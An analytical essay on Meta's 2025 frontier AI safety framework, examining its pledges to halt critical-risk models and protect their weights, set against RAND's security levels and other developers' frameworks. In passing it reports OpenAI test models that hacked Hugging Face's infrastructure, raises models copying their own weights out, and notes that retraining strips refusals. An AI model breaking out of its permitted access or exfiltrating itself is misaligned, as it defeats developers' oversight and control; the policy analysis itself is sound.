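# Meta's security pledges for critical-risk AI models, compared with Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's

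## Why stolen model weights matter and how their protection is graded

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models sets out in advance what it will do if one of those models becomes dangerous. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp and develops the Llama models, published its first framework in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, also have frameworks. Part of each document describes how the company intends to prevent the theft of a dangerous model's weights.

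### What a thief gets

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They encode what the model can do, and anyone who loads them onto suitable chips can run it. A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model, which is far cheaper. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) with a finished model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the network's parts connect, but RAND considered that harder to keep secret than the weights and possibly recoverable from them.

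A stolen copy of a model comes without most of the developer's safeguards. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes a model (the trained network, with its architecture and weights) from the system that a company builds around it. Ordinary users reach the model only through that system. Their requests go to the developer's servers, where the company can screen and log them, notice someone who repeatedly asks about nerve agents, and close the account. These controls are not part of the weights, so a thief can run the model without them.

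Stolen weights do retain the model's refusals, since developers train the model itself to decline certain requests. But whoever holds the weights can train the model further. *Winning Non-Trivial Project*, a security proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, says such restraints can be removed cheaply and quickly, citing a 2023 demonstration by Lermen and colleagues on Meta's Llama 2. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cited press reports about a model from the French company Mistral and, in March 2023, one of Meta's.

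Copying weights out of a developer's systems without permission is usually called exfiltration. An outsider, an employee or, in principle, a model could do it. The last possibility has become more plausible. CNA's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had hacked the infrastructure of the startup Hugging Face.

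Distillation is different from weight theft, though news coverage sometimes conflates them. An imitator sends a model huge numbers of questions through its public service and trains another model on the answers. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The imitator gets a similar model without accessing the original weights, so securing those weights better does little to prevent distillation. RAND did list distillation as a route of attack, and one defence it suggests is limiting how many queries a single account can make.

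### Why a company that gives models away needs locks

Meta became known in AI for open release, which means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. As RAND pointed out, guarding particular copies has no value after that. Theft is therefore not a concern for Llama 2, whose weights Meta has published.

The risk of theft applies to every model that Meta has trained and not yet released, and to any model it decides to keep. Meta (2025) said in its Frontier AI Framework that it intended to keep releasing models openly, but the framework has three risk tiers, and only models in the lowest are for release. These limits work only if the weights of withheld models stay secret. If a thief posts the weights of a model that Meta considered too dangerous to publish, nobody can undo the release. Every other developer runs the same risk, but open release was Meta's normal practice, so the company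 needs a rule for when to withhold a model.

Meta had promised before 2025 to secure its unreleased frontier weights and to limit access to staff "whose job function requires" it, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, an article from the Llama 2 period.

### The Seoul commitments

Meta wrote its safety framework to fulfil a voluntary commitment it made at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. There, Meta and fifteen other companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The others included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which was planned for France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic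 first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Meta's framework is dated 3 February 2025. Anthropic had already published a similar policy in September 2023.

The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below them, and in extreme cases "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments mention model weights twice. In a general list of good practice, the companies promise to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for proprietary and unreleased weights. In the passage on keeping risks within the thresholds, they promise to explain how they will go about "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights".

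The text doesn't define "robust", specify which attackers the controls should stop or list any measures. The companies should be somewhat transparent with the public about how they carry out their promises, but they may withhold anything that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. They should then share the fuller account with trusted parties such as their home governments.

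Each company therefore defined the word for itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that by December 2025, four more companies had joined the commitments and twelve developers had published frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found provisions on weight security in eleven of the twelve (Naver's was the exception) and conditions for halting development in eight. These figures count only the topics covered, so a framework with one weak commitment on security counts the same as one with ten strong ones. Some kind of scale is needed to tell them apart.

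### RAND's attackers and levels

For a 2024 report, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to armed break-ins. The experts then estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5.

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and describes each by the operation's number of people, time, budget and starting access. Each class has a corresponding security level, SL1 to SL5, which a system reaches if it can probably defeat operations of that class.

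| Level | Attacker class | Size of the operation | One typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Log which account opened the weights, and when |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Keep weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
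| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Cap in hardware the rate at which data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Store weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use |

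The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 should also have everything from SL1 and SL2. The steps between levels are uneven, with the attacker's budget growing tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Protection against insiders starts at SL3, so a company that stops at SL2 has planned for hackers but not for its own staff. RAND names insiders as one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

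The SL4 measure in the table works because model weights are very large files. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying them all would take about 23 days of continuous transfer, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of the experts thought such caps were extremely useful and would cause little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously hinder legitimate work.

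"SL3" can mean either a security goal or RAND's benchmark for reaching it, and the two tend to be blurred in pledges. The goal is a system that can probably defeat a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee. The benchmark is a list of measures that RAND's researchers estimated to be the minimum for reaching that goal. As a rule of thumb, they placed each defence at the lowest level where the matching attack looked feasible, and then adjusted the lists with experts. RAND was explicit that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

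A company can therefore implement every measure on the list and still miss the goal. If a researcher has left a second, less protected copy of the weights on another server, the guards and encryption around the main copy do little to prevent theft. A company can also reach the goal through measures that are not on the list. An auditor can check whether the listed measures are in place, but the claim that a syndicate would fail to steal the weights is an untested prediction.

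RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some held that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Experts therefore agree less about what protection "SL4" in a company's framework would provide than about "SL2", even where the wording is just as firm.

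RAND has also changed its view of the top level, SL5, which it judged "currently not possible" in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 facilities that a developer could build today with proven technology. They would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design covers running a finished model, but not training one or letting a research team experiment on it.

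*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the 2024 definitions of the attacker classes unchanged and adds a parallel scale for protecting know-how, such as training methods, which can leak in a conversation. Google DeepMind ties its security levels to RAND's. All five attacker classes are defined by human effort, in people, months and dollars, and none describes a model that tries to copy itself out of its developer's systems.

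### Six questions to put to a pledge

RAND's scale helps show which attackers a company means to stop, but a pledge can name a level and still commit the company to very little. Another RAND study, which drew on security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors, found that capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement are critical to compliance. For a company's promise about itself, these translate into roughly six questions.

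1. What triggers it? A test result is something others might check. If the trigger is the judgement of executives, they also control when the duty begins.
2. Which attackers does it cover? Holding off a lone hacker and holding off an intelligence service are different undertakings, and a pledge against "hacking" may leave out employees.
3. What measures does it name?
4. When must they be in place? A thief can take weights as soon as they exist, so a deadline set at public launch comes late. RAND also warned that some SL5 work could take years, which means a company cannot wait for the trigger before it starts.
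5. Who checks? The candidates are the security team itself, another part of the company, an outside auditor or a government.
6. What happens if the measures are not ready? Pausing training limits how dangerous the model can become, but the weights that exist already are still sitting on a disk.

Two invented pledges show how much the answers can vary. The first might read:

> We will protect our most advanced models with strong, industry-leading security, as appropriate to the risk.

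Here is another, for the same model:

> If a model passes our test for help with biological weapons, we will bring its weights to SL3 within 30 days. Staff will use them only through an interface that blocks copying, and two people must approve any exception. An outside auditor will test these controls twice a year and publish its verdict. Until the controls first pass this audit, we will pause the model's training and keep its weights offline.

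The vague pledge leaves all six questions open. "Most advanced" could mean one model or five, and "as appropriate" lets the company decide. Probably no break-in would prove the promise broken, since even strong security sometimes fails. The specific pledge answers all six questions, and an outsider could catch the company breaking it on several points, for example if a verdict were missing or a model were still in training on day 40 without a pass.

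Companies have some reason to worry that publishing security details helps thieves. RAND accepted that developers hold security information they cannot responsibly publish, and the Seoul text allows for this. But the specific pledge reveals very little. It names a class of attacker, two fairly ordinary controls and the existence of an auditor, and RAND's public benchmark for SL3 is far more detailed.

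A pledge can be specific without being strict. The second pledge stops at SL3, so it offers no assurance against a state intelligence service. It also covers the weights only once the model has passed the weapons test, and a thief could take them before then. A company that made only the vague pledge might have much better security, but outsiders couldn't tell.

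## Meta's 2025 pledge to stop developing a critical-risk model

In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it reached the highest of three risk tiers and the company could not mitigate the danger. Under the procedure, Meta would first pause development and look for obstacles that still stood between the model and a catastrophe. If it found one, it could amend the framework and resume training. This is more conditional than the promise described in Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*, which said Meta would "stop development altogether". In April 2026, fourteen months after making the pledge, Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which changed "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

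### Scope and tiers

The framework covers two fields, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said in the post announcing it, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), that this focus would let the company protect national security while promoting innovation.

Meta listed six catastrophic outcomes, three in each of those fields. They range from an automated break-in at a well-defended company to the development of biological weapons with new capabilities. Each outcome had to meet four criteria. Meta had to be able to trace a causal path to it and simulate part of that path. Its effects had to be devastating and large in scale. It had to be impossible to bring about with existing tools at that scale or cost. And the harm had to be immediate or beyond remedy.

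Meta's list of harms leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, loss of control over an AI system, and automated AI research. A model would therefore not count as critical just because it could automate AI research, though Meta did undertake to consider whether that ability might make a model better at causing the listed harms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, found that Meta gave no reason for these omissions beyond what can be inferred from its four criteria for including a harm.

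It's also slightly unclear whether the framework covers a Meta model that only matches its best rival. The introduction applies the framework to forthcoming models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but the glossary applies it only to models that exceed them.

| Tier | Meta's heading | Test | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | Pauses development, mitigates what it can and looks for remaining barriers to the catastrophe |
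| High | Do not release | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry one out | Mitigates the risk down to moderate |
| Moderate | Release | The model gives no significant uplift | Chooses mitigations to suit the test results and the release plan |

For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios, and for each scenario it gave examples of the skills a model would need. Meta starts testing on an early version of the model. If the model lacks those skills, training continues. If it has all of them, Meta tests whether it could enable the scenario.

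*Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a critique published by the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, in the week the framework came out, objected to the word "all" because a model that helped with only one important step would not count as critical. That is correct, but a model that greatly improves someone's performance on a key task belongs in the high tier, so Meta should not release it either.

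### What "uniquely enable" means

In the glossary, Meta described a uniquely enabling model as an essential controlling factor in an outcome. Under the test it gave there, a model is critical if "a specified threat scenario would not occur without this particular model".

Applying this test means imagining a world without the model but with everything else unchanged, including other companies' models. Suppose Meta trains a model that can break into a fully patched corporate network unaided, and a rival already sells access to one that can do the same. Criminals could use the rival's model, so the scenario would occur without Meta's. Read literally, the test would not classify Meta's model as critical, and it would not classify the rival's as critical either if the rival had the same rule.

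The Center for AI Policy raised this case and also asked about a small group of human experts who could design the same weapon. Meta's definition suggests an answer, but the company never addressed either case directly. It is also unclear whether a rival's model counts while it is still in testing, as the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 were.

A model that is no longer unique could drop from critical to moderate, skipping the high tier, where Meta still may not release it. The high tier depends on significant uplift, and Meta defined uplift studies as experiments in which the control group has textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". If the control group can use the rival's equally capable model, Meta's model adds nothing and would be rated moderate. Meta could then publish the weights, giving up the controls that the rival still has over its own users.

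Measuring risk this way has some merit, because if anyone can already download a dangerous model, withholding a second one protects hardly anyone and hurts its developer considerably. Stelling and colleagues cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. They also note that when companies measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standard lowers the baseline for the rest. The argument for relative thresholds seems strongest where the danger is already public and is much weaker for the first open release of a kind of model that rivals keep on their own servers. Meta's definition does not distinguish between these cases.

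Meta made this comparison when it assessed Code World Model, a fairly small model for writing code. It rated the model moderate risk in a technical report, *CWM* (2025), and described the tests at length in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The testers compared the model with three others that anyone could download: Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, Code World Model solved 10 and the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four took full control of any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that an open release was unlikely to add meaningfully to the existing risk, and released the model.

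A model this weak at hacking would probably also have passed an absolute test, so we can't tell from this case how Meta would treat a dangerous model if a rival's model were also dangerous. Meta chose downloadable models as its baseline, which avoided using a closed competitor to justify an open release, but its framework does not require that choice.

### Where mitigation comes in

Meta pledged to stop developing a model only if it cannot mitigate the risk, but it worded this condition inconsistently. In the table of tiers and the explanation of threat modelling, a model is critical-risk only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk. In the passage introducing the table, a model is critical-risk if it would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta stops development if it also finds that it cannot mitigate the risk. The glossary test quoted above does not mention mitigation.

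Under any of these wordings, Meta may keep developing a dangerous model that it has found a way to make safe. The wordings differ on when the critical tier begins. If a model is critical as soon as it uniquely enables a threat scenario, the tier's access limits apply immediately. If the definition also requires that mitigation has failed, a model could have the dangerous ability for weeks while engineers try to contain it, and it would not yet be critical or subject to those limits. Strictly speaking, it would not be high-risk either, because Meta reserved that tier for models that do not enable any threat scenario.

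The phrase "in the proposed deployment context" lets Meta take a model out of the critical tier by proposing a narrower release. The company distinguished three kinds of release: use inside Meta or in its own products, access for a few trusted partners, and full publication. Meta may be able to manage a risk in a chatbot that runs on its own servers behind a filter, even if it couldn't mitigate that risk in a published model, which users can retrain. Narrowing the release would often be the right decision. But the narrower release that lowers a model's rating wouldn't make the model any less dangerous if stolen, because the thief would get the weights without the filter.

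Meta pledged to prepare each model for testing with the tools that a particular attacker might use, given the type of release it proposes. The Code World Model assessment fell short of this in one respect. Meta acknowledged that the testers did not retrain the model to remove its refusals or improve its harmful skills, because they assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. They left such tests for future assessments. This is a serious gap for a model whose weights anyone can download, because one person who knows how to retrain it is enough to exploit it.

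### From stop to pause to reclassification

Although Meta headed the critical tier "Stop development", its instructions begin with a pause. The pause starts when a model "appears to uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Meta therefore doesn't have to wait until mitigation has failed, and on this point the procedure is stricter than the table's definition of the tier. Meta then set out four steps, which it lettered:

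- Step a: Meta mitigates the risk down to moderate levels, as far as possible.
- Step b: It runs a threat modelling exercise to find out whether other barriers to the catastrophe exist.
- Step c: If they do, Meta adds new threat scenarios to the framework, repeats its assessments and assigns the model to the appropriate tier.
- Step d: If they don't, Meta keeps looking for mitigations and does not develop the model further until it has identified adequate ones.

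According to a later passage from Meta, the model can move to the high tier after step c, once the framework contains the new scenarios. Meta may then continue training the model but still may not release it. Only step d requires Meta to stop developing the model. Meta may resume once it has "identified" adequate mitigations, which is a weaker condition than having built and tested them.

Meta's reason for step c is that each threat scenario describes only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, which also depends on many things outside the model. If a model cannot get an attacker through that part, the path is closed, but an attacker who does get through may still fail elsewhere. For instance, someone whom a model has taught to carry out difficult laboratory protocols still has to obtain a pathogen and find a way to spread it. On this view, a model that enables one scenario is a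 reason to examine the rest of the path, and halting the model indefinitely because one of several barriers is gone would be excessive.

The logic is sound up to a point, but Meta also described its threat scenarios as "potentially sufficient to produce a catastrophic outcome". If a scenario really is sufficient, there are no further barriers to find. Meta may have included "potentially" to allow for this, with step b checking whether the first list was right. Even so, the company should have done much of that checking when it wrote the list, before the future of an expensive, half-trained model depended on the result.

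The main problem with the procedure is that the company that has to stop also writes the test, and can rewrite it while the stop is in force. Meta set no limit on how many scenarios it could add, did not define how strong a remaining barrier has to be, and did not require anyone outside the company to agree. The barrier also does not have to last. If Meta moves a model from critical to high risk and then mitigates the risk down to moderate, it can publish the weights, and it cannot take them back if the barrier falls a year later.

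Meta cannot end the pause just by declaring the model safe. It has to write a new scenario and test the model against it, and anyone comparing two published versions of the framework could see the addition. But the four steps do not require Meta to publish the new version before training resumes, or to name the model that prompted it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Meta had honestly found the first scenario too crude or had reached that conclusion under commercial pressure.

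Stelling and colleagues gave this part of the framework 50%, the joint highest mark among the twelve companies, for a clear commitment and process, though they noted that the word "uniquely" weakens it. The mark deserves limited weight because xAI scored the same for a non-binding statement that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

### A corporate break-in, step by step

Meta's first cyber outcome is an automated break-in at a large company that has patched its software and requires a second factor at login. In the matching threat scenario, an AI system carries out the whole attack, from entering the network to stealing trade secrets or demanding a ransom, quickly or for much less than criminals charge. Meta's example skill is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges (contests in which players hack deliberately vulnerable systems) as well as a professional.

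Suppose an unreleased Meta model has that skill. Meta builds a replica of a corporate network, and the model takes it over in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars. No other model can do this. Meta had planned to release the model openly but pauses development instead.

Under step a, Meta trains the model to refuse hacking requests. Testers undo the refusals with a little retraining, so the mitigation wouldn't work if Meta published the weights. Meta could instead propose to run the model only on its own servers, behind filters. If the filters worked, the model would no longer meet the table's definition of critical.

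Suppose Meta follows its plan. Under step b, one of the experts points out that nobody was defending the replica, whereas a real company's security team might notice the intruder and cut it off. The complaint is realistic, since Meta listed intrusion detection and defenders' responses among the things its Code World Model tests did not cover. Under step c, Meta adds a scenario in which the model must complete the break-in while defenders respond. The simulated defenders catch the model every time, so Meta reclassifies the model as high risk and resumes training.

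It is hard to say whether Meta has learned something here or found an excuse. The original scenario already specified an environment with "state of the art security best practices", and most security professionals would include monitoring among those. If they are right, the first test was incomplete, and Meta needed to repeat it with monitoring in place rather than create a new scenario.

This example also fits Meta's general argument poorly. A laboratory protocol is only part of a biological attack, but the cyber scenario and the cyber outcome are nearly the same event, since in both an AI system breaks into a well-defended company from start to finish. That leaves little room for another barrier between them. Step c will therefore probably apply rarely to cyber risks, and a reclassification on those grounds would deserve considerable suspicion.

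If the experts had found no barrier, Meta would have gone to step d and kept development on hold. But if another company then started selling a comparable model, Meta could argue that the scenario would now occur even without Meta's model, and the critical rating would lapse even though Meta had not mitigated any risk.

### Who decides, and what has to stop

Meta mostly describes how it decides whether to release a model. Research or product teams, joined as needed by reviewers from other disciplines, assess the risk that remains after mitigation. "A leadership team" then asks for more testing, requires more mitigation or approves the release. Meta wrote that senior decision-makers give final approval to judgements of uplift after numerous experts have taken part, including some from outside the company "where appropriate". It did not name a person or committee, or specify who orders or lifts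 a pause.

Meta set no numerical thresholds because it considered the science of evaluation too immature for them, so the ratings come from expert deliberation. Meta may well have been right about the science in early 2025, but without thresholds, an outsider with all of its test results could not work out which tier a model belonged in. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for having a defined protocol for release and development decisions, and 25% on whether it has a management committee for risk, based on its single mention of a leadership team. Meta scored 15% for governance as a whole, below the median of 20%.

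Meta pledged to stop "development", which it defined as training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before deployment or release. Taken literally, this would rule out the work that Meta prescribes for the pause, because fine-tuning is the first mitigation on its list of examples and step c calls for new evaluations. Meta presumably meant to stop making the model more capable while safety work continued, but it didn't make that distinction. The distinction can be hard to make, since the same round of fine-tuning can make a model both safer and more useful.

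A halt to development does not by itself prevent staff from using the model, because Meta classed internal use as a kind of release. For the high tier, Meta's more detailed wording forbids only external release, which suggests that internal use may continue. For the critical tier, the only control on internal use is the limit on who has access. Meta also promised not to develop "the model" further but did not mention successors, so it is unclear whether it could start a new model with the same data and methods.

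The biggest omission is that none of the four steps requires Meta to delete a model that already exists, take it offline or go back to an earlier, weaker version. Developers save copies of a model during training, and Meta's own tests begin on one of these, so by the time a model appears to enable a threat scenario, at least one copy with that ability is in storage. Stelling and colleagues asked for more detail on how Meta would stop development and contain the model in the meantime. They also found no provision for withdrawing a model already in use, and thought this probably reflected Meta's practice of open release. A stopped model would thus stay on Meta's systems with its dangerous abilities intact, and only the access limits and the protection against theft would keep it there.

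## Meta's 2025 pledge to limit access and prevent theft of the weights

The framework's table of risk tiers has a separate column for security. In its one-sentence entry for a critical-risk model, Meta pledges to limit who may have access to the model and to protect it against theft.

| Tier | Access | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "strictly limited to a small number of experts" | Protections against hacking or exfiltration, "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
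| High | "limited to a core research team" | Protections against hacking or exfiltration, with no qualifier |
| Moderate | Depends on how Meta plans to release the model | Depends on how Meta plans to release the model |

The rest of the framework adds very little to this pledge. Meta's glossary defines "release" and "residual risk" but not "access", "experts", "core research team" or "exfiltration". Its examples of mitigations, such as fine-tuning, misuse filters and sanctions screening, address a model's behavior and its users, not theft. Meta also did not mention protecting weights in its three areas for further research.

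### A small number of experts

The effect of the access limit depends on what "access" means. If it covers any use of the model, Meta could not give a critical-risk model to its whole staff as a coding assistant. If it covers only the weight files, thousands of employees could still use the model through an internal service. The glossary supports the broader meaning, because Meta counts internal deployment among the ways to "give access to our models".

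Meta gave no figure for "a small number", so it could mean ten people or several hundred. The experts need not be employees, since elsewhere in the framework Meta also uses the word for outside specialists. System administrators may be able to read every file on the servers that hold the weights without being experts on the model. On a strict reading, Meta would have to deny them access or count them among the small number, but it didn't address this.

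A short access list leaves a thief with fewer people to bribe or trick. But one insider who can copy the files is enough for a theft, and Meta did not say whether its experts could copy them. RAND's SL3 benchmark addresses this risk by letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard. A hundred people using such software might well pose less risk than five with ordinary access to the files.

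Meta presumably meant the group with access to critical-risk models to be smaller than the "core research team" for high-risk ones, but the wording doesn't guarantee it. A model's core team could have 15 people and its "small number of experts" 40. The two groups might hardly overlap, because the researchers who build a model are not necessarily the best judges of whether it could help someone make a pathogen. In the excerpts METR collected, Microsoft instead defines access by job, limiting the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams.

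### Feasible and practicable

"Hacking" suggests outsiders breaking in. "Exfiltration" is broader because it includes an employee copying the weights out of the company's systems, so Meta's sentence implicitly covers insiders. It arguably also covers a model that copies itself out. Neither word clearly covers an employee who secretly alters the weights without copying them.

The words "technically feasible" excuse Meta only from measures that do not exist or do not work. This part of the qualifier also requires more as technology improves. For example, a pledge to do whatever is feasible would not have needed redrafting when RAND revised its view of SL5.

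Meta's pledge covers only measures that are both feasible and "commercially practicable." The second condition is more troubling because it lets Meta leave out a control that would work if it costs too much or slows research too much. Meta did not say how much is too much, or who decides. For example, RAND proposed capping the rate at which data can leave the weight store, but its experts disagreed about how much such caps would hinder legitimate work. Meta could therefore find credible expert support for either adopting a cap or rejecting it.

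It is also unclear what Meta would weigh the cost of security against. A critical-risk model whose development has stopped earns nothing, because Meta can neither release nor improve it. Hardly any protection would be practicable if Meta compared the cost with the income from that one model, while nearly all protection would be practicable if it considered what the whole company could afford.

The pledge sets a loose minimum, because Meta could hardly call inexpensive SL1 and SL2 measures impracticable, such as logging who opens the weights and keeping them off laptops. It could more easily call more expensive measures impracticable and leave them out.

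Cheap measures would probably not be enough, though. If a model was rated critical because it broke into a well-defended corporate network in tests, an employee might be able to use it to break into Meta's network too.

### A firmer promise for the less dangerous model

Taken literally, Meta's promise to protect a high-risk model is firmer than its promise to protect a critical-risk one, because only the critical-risk promise has an exception for cost or feasibility. Meta seems unlikely to have wanted weaker security for its most dangerous models, and the wording has several other possible explanations.

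Meta may have meant "insofar as" to demand effort, as in "help as far as you can". A critical-risk model would then get every feasible and practicable protection, and a high-risk model would get only some protection. The high-tier wording does allow weak protections, because protections "to prevent hacking" need only have that aim, and even a password does. But Meta never described the critical-tier protections as stronger or additional, and it would be odd to attach a commercial limit to a demand for maximum effort.

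Meta may instead have been candid about who would try to steal such a model. A model that uniquely enabled a catastrophe would interest intelligence services, and no company can be sure of keeping them out. That would justify the phrase "technically feasible" but not "commercially practicable", and the table doesn't connect the tiers to different attackers.

Meta may have intended the tiers to be cumulative, like RAND's levels, though it doesn't state this in the table. A critical-risk model would then keep the unqualified protections of the high tier, and the qualifier would apply only to the extra ones. Meta may also have drafted the table carelessly, since it worded the role of mitigation inconsistently too.

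The text shows only that Meta planned to give fewer people access as risk rose, or at least to enforce the limit more strictly. Meta did not commit to protecting a critical-risk model against theft any better than a high-risk one, but the wording is not good evidence that it intended to protect the critical-risk model less.

### The six questions

| Question | Meta's answer for a critical-risk model |
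|---|---|
| What triggers the pledge? | Meta's own risk rating, which has no numerical threshold |
| Which attackers does it cover? | No class of attacker named |
| What measures does it name? | The access limit, but no technical control |
| When must they be in place? | No deadline |
| Who checks? | No auditor or internal reviewer named |
| What if the measures are not ready? | No consequence stated |

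Security depends on a model's risk rating, so it can loosen when the rating changes. If Meta finds another barrier to catastrophe and moves a model from critical to high, the core research team may have access again, even though the weights are the same.

Meta's analysis of who might misuse a model covered both states and non-state groups, with high and low skills. One of its scenarios involves a group "with extensive resources" developing a new biological agent. Such a group could presumably also pay for a serious attempt to steal the model, but Meta did not extend the analysis to theft.

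The lack of a stated consequence matters most for high-risk models, which Meta may keep training. Its pledge to stop development depends on whether it can mitigate a model's danger, not on whether the weights are secure. If the protections for a high-risk model's weights weren't ready, Meta would be breaking its security pledge, but the framework would not require it to pause training.

Meta considers security in one part of its risk assessments. When it tests the safeguards of a model it doesn't plan to release externally, it takes into account the model's narrower availability and the measures against unauthorised access. This is reasonable, since it matters less that a model's refusals are easy to bypass if few people can reach the model. But a favourable assessment may then depend on protections whose strength no outsider can judge.

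Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for setting a security requirement for each tier and 10% for describing the measures. Meta got the higher mark because it said security would vary with risk, which some other companies did not say. The scores measure whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so the 75% does not mean the access limits would work.

### Weights exist before the rating does

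A model's weights exist from the first day of training, but Meta's stricter protections depend on a "critical" rating that can come months later. Meta first tests an early version of the model and "typically" repeats the tests as training nears its end or finishes. It assigns that rating only after further tests.

Suppose Meta starts training a model in January and plans to release it openly. The model is harmless when Meta tests it in February. By April it can carry out a complete corporate break-in, but the next full round of tests is in June. Meta confirms the result in July and then restricts access to a few experts. Between April and July, the dangerous weights have whatever security Meta gives an unrated model. The closest rule in the table, for moderate risk, makes security depend on the release strategy, and a company has little reason to spend heavily on guarding files it intends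 to publish. The July restriction can't recover a copy stolen in May or copies that staff made while access was still wide.

Meta's monitoring could shorten the gap. The company tracks a model's performance throughout development and treats signs of the relevant skills as a reason to test further, so it might catch this model in May. But it set no interval for full evaluations, either in time or in computing power used. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 0% for evaluation frequency and gave Anthropic, which set both kinds of interval, 100%.

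Meta also promised to do threat modelling in advance if it expected a model to significantly exceed the current frontier. That would have been a natural point to tighten security, but Meta attached no security measure to it.

Tests can also miss a capability. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticises several developers for treating what a model achieves in tests as the most it can do. Results show only a minimum, because later users may get more out of the model through retraining. The paper inserts words into one of Meta's sentences to show that its thresholds prompt action only if Meta's test results indicate that a model might have reached them. If the testers underrate a dangerous model, Meta won't apply the critical-tier protections. The three writers think that building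 superintelligence now would most likely end in disaster, but this argument doesn't depend on that view.

Other companies had already arranged to start protection earlier. METR's excerpts show that OpenAI requires additional safeguards both for models that have reached its critical level and for those it forecasts will reach it. Microsoft gives baseline protection to any model capable enough to trigger its preliminary assessment. Both rules allow protection to begin before a full evaluation is complete, though forecasts and preliminary tests can also be wrong.

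### What Meta had said in 2023

In an October 2023 statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) had already made a broader promise to treat all its unreleased frontier weights as core intellectual property. The statement included the earlier promise to limit access to people whose jobs required it. Meta also said it would run an insider threat detection programme consistent with how it protects its most valuable trade secrets, and would handle the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" to reduce the risk of an unapproved release. It described its computing environments as actively managed and physically secured.

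This wording avoids much of the timing problem because it applies to unreleased frontier weights whatever their risk tier. It lists insiders as a threat and has no exception for cost. It is still much less specific than the pledge imagined earlier, because Meta named neither outside attackers nor an auditor, and the word "appropriately" leaves much to Meta's judgement.

Meta neither repeated nor withdrew these promises in the 2025 framework. The critical-tier sentence may have added a restriction to the existing programme, or the framework may have replaced the earlier promises, in which case Meta was promising less than before. The first seems likelier, because Meta would probably not end its insider programme over a document that doesn't mention it.

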